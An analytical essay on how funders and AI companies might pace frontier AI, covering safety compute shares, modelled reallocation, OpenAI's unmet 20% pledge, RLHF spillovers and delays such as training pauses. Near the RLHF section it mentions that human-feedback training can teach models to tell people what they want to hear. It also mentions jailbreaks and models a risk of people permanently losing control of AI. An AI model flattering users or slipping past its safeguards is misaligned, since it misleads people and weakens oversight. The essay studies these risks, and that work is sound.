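The delays suggest that a funder should not spend much more on finding flaws, since maintainers already have thousands waiting to be fixed. Paying people to review and test patches would shorten the queue, and adding automatic updates to equipment that lacks them would protect users sooner once a patch exists. Both could start now and would still help if the lag of open-weight models shrank to four months.

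## How much funding would change the order in AI, and would it speed up capabilities too?

AI companies already do some safety research, so the effect of new money depends partly on how much they do. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If all the rest went to making models more capable, that work received nearly 16 times as much computing power as safety.

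The 6% is rough because Anthropic runs its computers as a single pool and sorted the work using best-effort labels, as the economist Li Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Anthropic also warned that the share does not measure total effort, since safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Other companies may well devote a smaller share to safety, since Anthropic's founders were worried about the dangers of AI.

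According to Gan's report on Anthropic's accounts, the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. In the first half of the year, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, internal use and free users. If research took all of that 73%, a 6% share for safety would be worth about $240 million a quarter, or $80 million a month. Britain's Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call planned to spend roughly one month's worth of that between them. The comparison is loose because grants pay largely for people rather than chips, but a small change in one company's priorities could shift more money than a whole public programme provides.

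The figures also depend on what counts as safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen count computing power as capability research if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. By that definition, Anthropic's share could be lower than 6%. Their sample disclosure gives 64% of a company's computing power to capability research and 4% to other research, which makes other research about 6% of the research total. They chose these numbers to illustrate the format, so the match with Anthropic's figure is not evidence.

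AI companies have reasons to spend too little on safety research, and these are also reasons for outsiders to fund it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the research has large upfront fixed costs and that much of the benefit goes to rivals who learn from it. Access to chips need not be an obstacle, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

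### How much effort does an earlier date take?

Research rarely speeds up in proportion to effort. Suppose its speed rises with the square root of effort, and a protective tool is due in 6 years at the present rate. Doubling the effort would make the research about 1.41 (√2) times as fast, so the tool would arrive in about 4.2 years (6 / 1.41). Halving the wait to 3 years would take four times the effort.

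| Effort | Wait for the tool | Time gained | Gain per extra unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | 6 years | None | – |
| 2 times | 4.2 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 4 times | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 9 times | 2 years | 4 years | 6 months |
| 16 times | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 3.6 months |

If the tool is due in *P* years and the danger in *D*, making them arrive together takes (*P* / *D*)² times the present effort. Amodei's 2025 forecasts put the interpretability scan 5 to 10 years away and very powerful AI perhaps only 2, so closing the gap would have taken 6.25 to 25 times the effort. Starting from 6% of Anthropic's research computing power, that means 37.5% at the low end and 150% at the high end, which the company could not reach by reallocating what it has. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety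 and ethical use. A third is about 5.6 times Anthropic's 6%, a little less than the 6.25 times needed at the low end.

The square root is an assumption, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If speed rose with effort to the power of 0.3, the lower figure would be about 21 times the present effort instead of 6.25. Returns could also be better than the square root implies. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling only the computing power makes research 1.37 times as fast, and doubling only the labour makes it 1.46 times as fast. Doubling both doubles the speed, because each researcher still has as many chips as before. A funder who pays for both chips and researchers may do much better than the table suggests, although part of the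 money for researchers will go into higher wages.

### Gan's model of where the effort should come from

A company can also do more safety research without a larger budget by moving computing power from other uses. Gan models a company that, at "full speed", gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The company starts with AI that can automate coding, and 18 months later has AI that outperforms top human experts. Its computing power doubles every six months.

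The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so halving its share of computing power cuts its speed to 71%. But 18 months of progress would take only 4.1 months longer, because the company would have more chips by the time it reached the later stages.

Half of safety learning happens without any dedicated computing power, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

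The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan's hazard equation, in words, is:

danger per month = (danger from using models this capable + danger from each advance × speed of advance) × the fraction that safety knowledge has not removed

The first kind of danger builds up with time, so slower progress prolongs it. The second depends on how far capabilities advance, however long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both, and at the normal rate of research, eight months of learning halves the remaining danger.

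A company can get more computing power for safety by taking it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service, but every capability still arrives on its original date. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which leaves more time to learn before each new capability. But the company then spends longer running models that are already dangerous, and customers wait longer for better ones.

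Gan compares the options by allowing customers to lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. The best source of computing power depends on whether customers can use the research computers as soon as the work is finished. If they can, customers lose a lot of service from delay, so it is better to take the computing power from them during the 18 months. If they can't, they lose less from delay, and some of the computing power should come from capability research too.

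That conclusion depends on how the company initially divides its computing power. When capability research takes more than 64%, slowing it is the cheaper way to get chips for safety work, even if customers could use every chip this frees. Anthropic's 73% is above that level, so Gan concludes that its extra safety work should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share alone might be below 64%.

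The best plans do most of the safety work early, because knowledge gained early reduces danger in every month that follows. Customers also lose less when computing power is taken from them early, because the models are weaker then and less useful to them. In the best plan that takes computing power only from customers, safety work starts with more than a third of the total, and its share falls to the usual 5% about halfway through the advance in capability.

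| | High-risk scenario | Lower-risk scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% |
| With early safety work paid for by customers | 51% | 14% |

In the high-risk scenario, spending the same budget at a constant rate would only reduce the chance to 58%, so the timing of the spending accounts for more than a quarter of the improvement.

These numbers follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. The plan removes about 49% of the accumulated danger in both scenarios, so the second, which starts from a lower risk, isn't independent support for the policy.

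The assumption that the danger ends after the 18 months matters most. If the danger continues, a constant plan with the same budget still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The productivity of safety research matters too. If it were less than about a sixth of the assumed level, slowing capability research would by itself increase the total danger, because people would spend longer with dangerous models and learn little in the extra time.

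### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Gan assumes that someone can enforce the division of computing power. OpenAI's experience shows how hard that may be when a company has to enforce it on itself. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems in that time.

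Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year, moving some of its members to other groups. The company continued to do safety research elsewhere. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and had never given it anything close to the promised 20% of computing power.

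The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If a company's total doubles every year, a fifth of today's total is 2.5% of the total three years later. A shrinking share isn't necessarily a mistake, since the share in Gan's best plan also starts high and falls. But that plan works because the company uses the computing power early, and Leike's team had trouble getting it in the first year.

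### How alignment research helped to make chatbots useful

Safety research can also speed up capabilities. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would probably break down within a decade. Clancy (2024) replies in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that even several years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform society.

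Human-feedback training is the best-known example of the problem. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 as a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down as a formula. They taught a simulated figure to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

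In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but lacked this training. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained in a similar way, in November 2022.

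Christiano defended the research in early 2023. He argued that researchers needed a simple, working method before they could study harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge. He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden what models could do, making progress slower at first but causing a more sudden jump later.

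Critics replied that ChatGPT had drawn enormous attention and investment into AI, which could matter far more than the technical improvement. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI less than two months after the release, though newspapers had reported talks between the companies before ChatGPT came out.

Google's experience supports part of Christiano's defence. By early 2022 it had built LaMDA, a fluent chatbot trained on examples that people had written or rated, without the reinforcement learning that ChatGPT used. A popular chatbot would therefore probably have appeared fairly soon without the alignment research. The research may still have brought the investment boom forward by months, and nobody has a good way to measure how many. Whether the research was worth the possible speedup also depends on how much the method has improved safety. It made models more polite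 and less likely to help with obvious crimes, but it can also teach them to tell people what they want to hear.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is, so paying for improvement on them might not avoid spillovers. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined the results of ordinary ability tests into one capability score for each of several dozen language models, then checked how closely scores on various safety tests followed it.

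Scores on many of the safety tests closely followed models' general ability. On a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, for example, the correlation was about 0.8. Resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, had little connection with general ability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

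The correlations come from models that are now obsolete, so a funder would need to measure them again on current ones. They also don't show that work on truthfulness makes a model more capable, because greater capability could instead make models more truthful. In that case, a funder would still have a reason to spend the money elsewhere, because truthfulness would improve as companies built better models and a grant for it might add little.

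Recent work tries to classify research projects instead of test scores. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest such definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company couldn't use its remaining computing power for safety. Dean and Larsen suggest having outside auditors check the accounts, which they think could keep errors to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. That error would be small for capability research but about as large as the whole share that Anthropic reported for safety.

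Gan's results suggest that classifying projects could be worth the effort. Gan tested a constant plan, fixed in advance, against 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the versions without spillovers from safety work to capabilities, knowing beforehand which version was true would have reduced the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. In those with spillovers, it could have reduced the chance by up to 5.9 points, because such work costs customers less and a planner who knew this could have afforded more of it.

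### How much spillover would cancel the gain?

The size of the spillover matters more than whether there is one. Suppose the tool is due in 6 years and the danger in 4, so people face the danger for 2 years without the tool. Safety research has 6 units of effort and capability research has 94, as in Anthropic's estimate, and the square-root rule applies to both. If a funder doubles the safety effort, the tool arrives in 4.2 years instead.

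| Effect on capability research | Danger arrives | Time without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 3 months |
| Half of the new safety work also advances capabilities | 3.9 years | 4 months |
| New investment doubles capability effort | 2.8 years | 17 months |
| New investment quadruples capability effort | 2 years | 27 months |

In the second row, the spillover adds only 3 units to the 94 already going into capabilities, so it brings the danger forward by about three weeks. Christiano similarly argued that safety researchers are too few to contribute much to overall progress by accident. An ordinary spillover is therefore a weak reason to refuse a grant while capability research is so much larger.

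The last two rows illustrate the critics' worry about ChatGPT. If a safety result makes AI much more profitable, it can attract far more investment than the original research received. In this example, the funder leaves people worse off if capability effort more than about triples. Few projects are likely to have such a large effect, and some of the investment would have come anyway. But a funder should be most careful with research that removes a major obstacle to selling AI. A tool that finds hidden faults may carry a similar risk if faults are stopping companies from using AI agents for important work.

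Small spillovers would also matter more if safety research grew to a third of the total, as Bengio and colleagues proposed. If half of that safety research also advanced capabilities, it would add a quarter to the effort going directly into capabilities.

### Paying for research or waiting

Slowing capability research also closes this gap. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, called on companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security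 of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay is substantial for Anthropic but may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. One reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's other research continues. The company can test ideas on smaller models during the six weeks and use them when training starts.

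Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. This could matter more, because its models now do much of that work. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

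A limit on computing power might achieve more. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in the blog version of their proposal that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Tadepalli also favours restricting computing power. After allowing for Anthropic's growing supply of chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the recent acceleration in the company's research to AI itself, whereas the evaluation group METR attributed 80% to it.

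The last two columns of the table show how much extra safety effort would gain as much time as each delay, according to the square-root rule.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Extra effort to match it, tool due in 6 years | Extra effort to match it, tool due in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | About 0.2% | About 0.7% |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | 37 days | 3.5% | 11% |
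| 60-day wait | 126 days | 13% | 46% |
| 15% cap on capability research | About a year | 44% | 300% |

The estimates concern slightly different milestones, and all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they could share the same errors. The rows for waiting periods also assume that the rule stays in force throughout. But the differences between the rows are large. Adding 0.2% to safety effort is easy and would affect the gap as much as a six-week training delay. Adding 300% within two years would be extremely difficult, so a strong and widely observed cap would be more valuable than funding if little time remained. This comparison leaves out what Anthropic does with its six weeks. If better security prevents theft of the model's weights, the delay could be worth far more than 2–3 days.

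People disagree about how much time would be enough. In an earlier essay that Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Larsen and Dean expect that the year gained by their cap would not be enough on its own, and they would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

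A company can also bring the safety tool forward and delay the danger at the same time by moving people and chips from capability research to safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic is reassigning a significant number of its researchers this way. In the example with 6 and 94 units, moving 6 units would bring the tool forward by 21 months but delay the danger by less than 2 months, even if every company did the same. Almost all of the gain comes from the additional safety research, because moving 6 units doubles safety research but cuts capability research by only about 6%.
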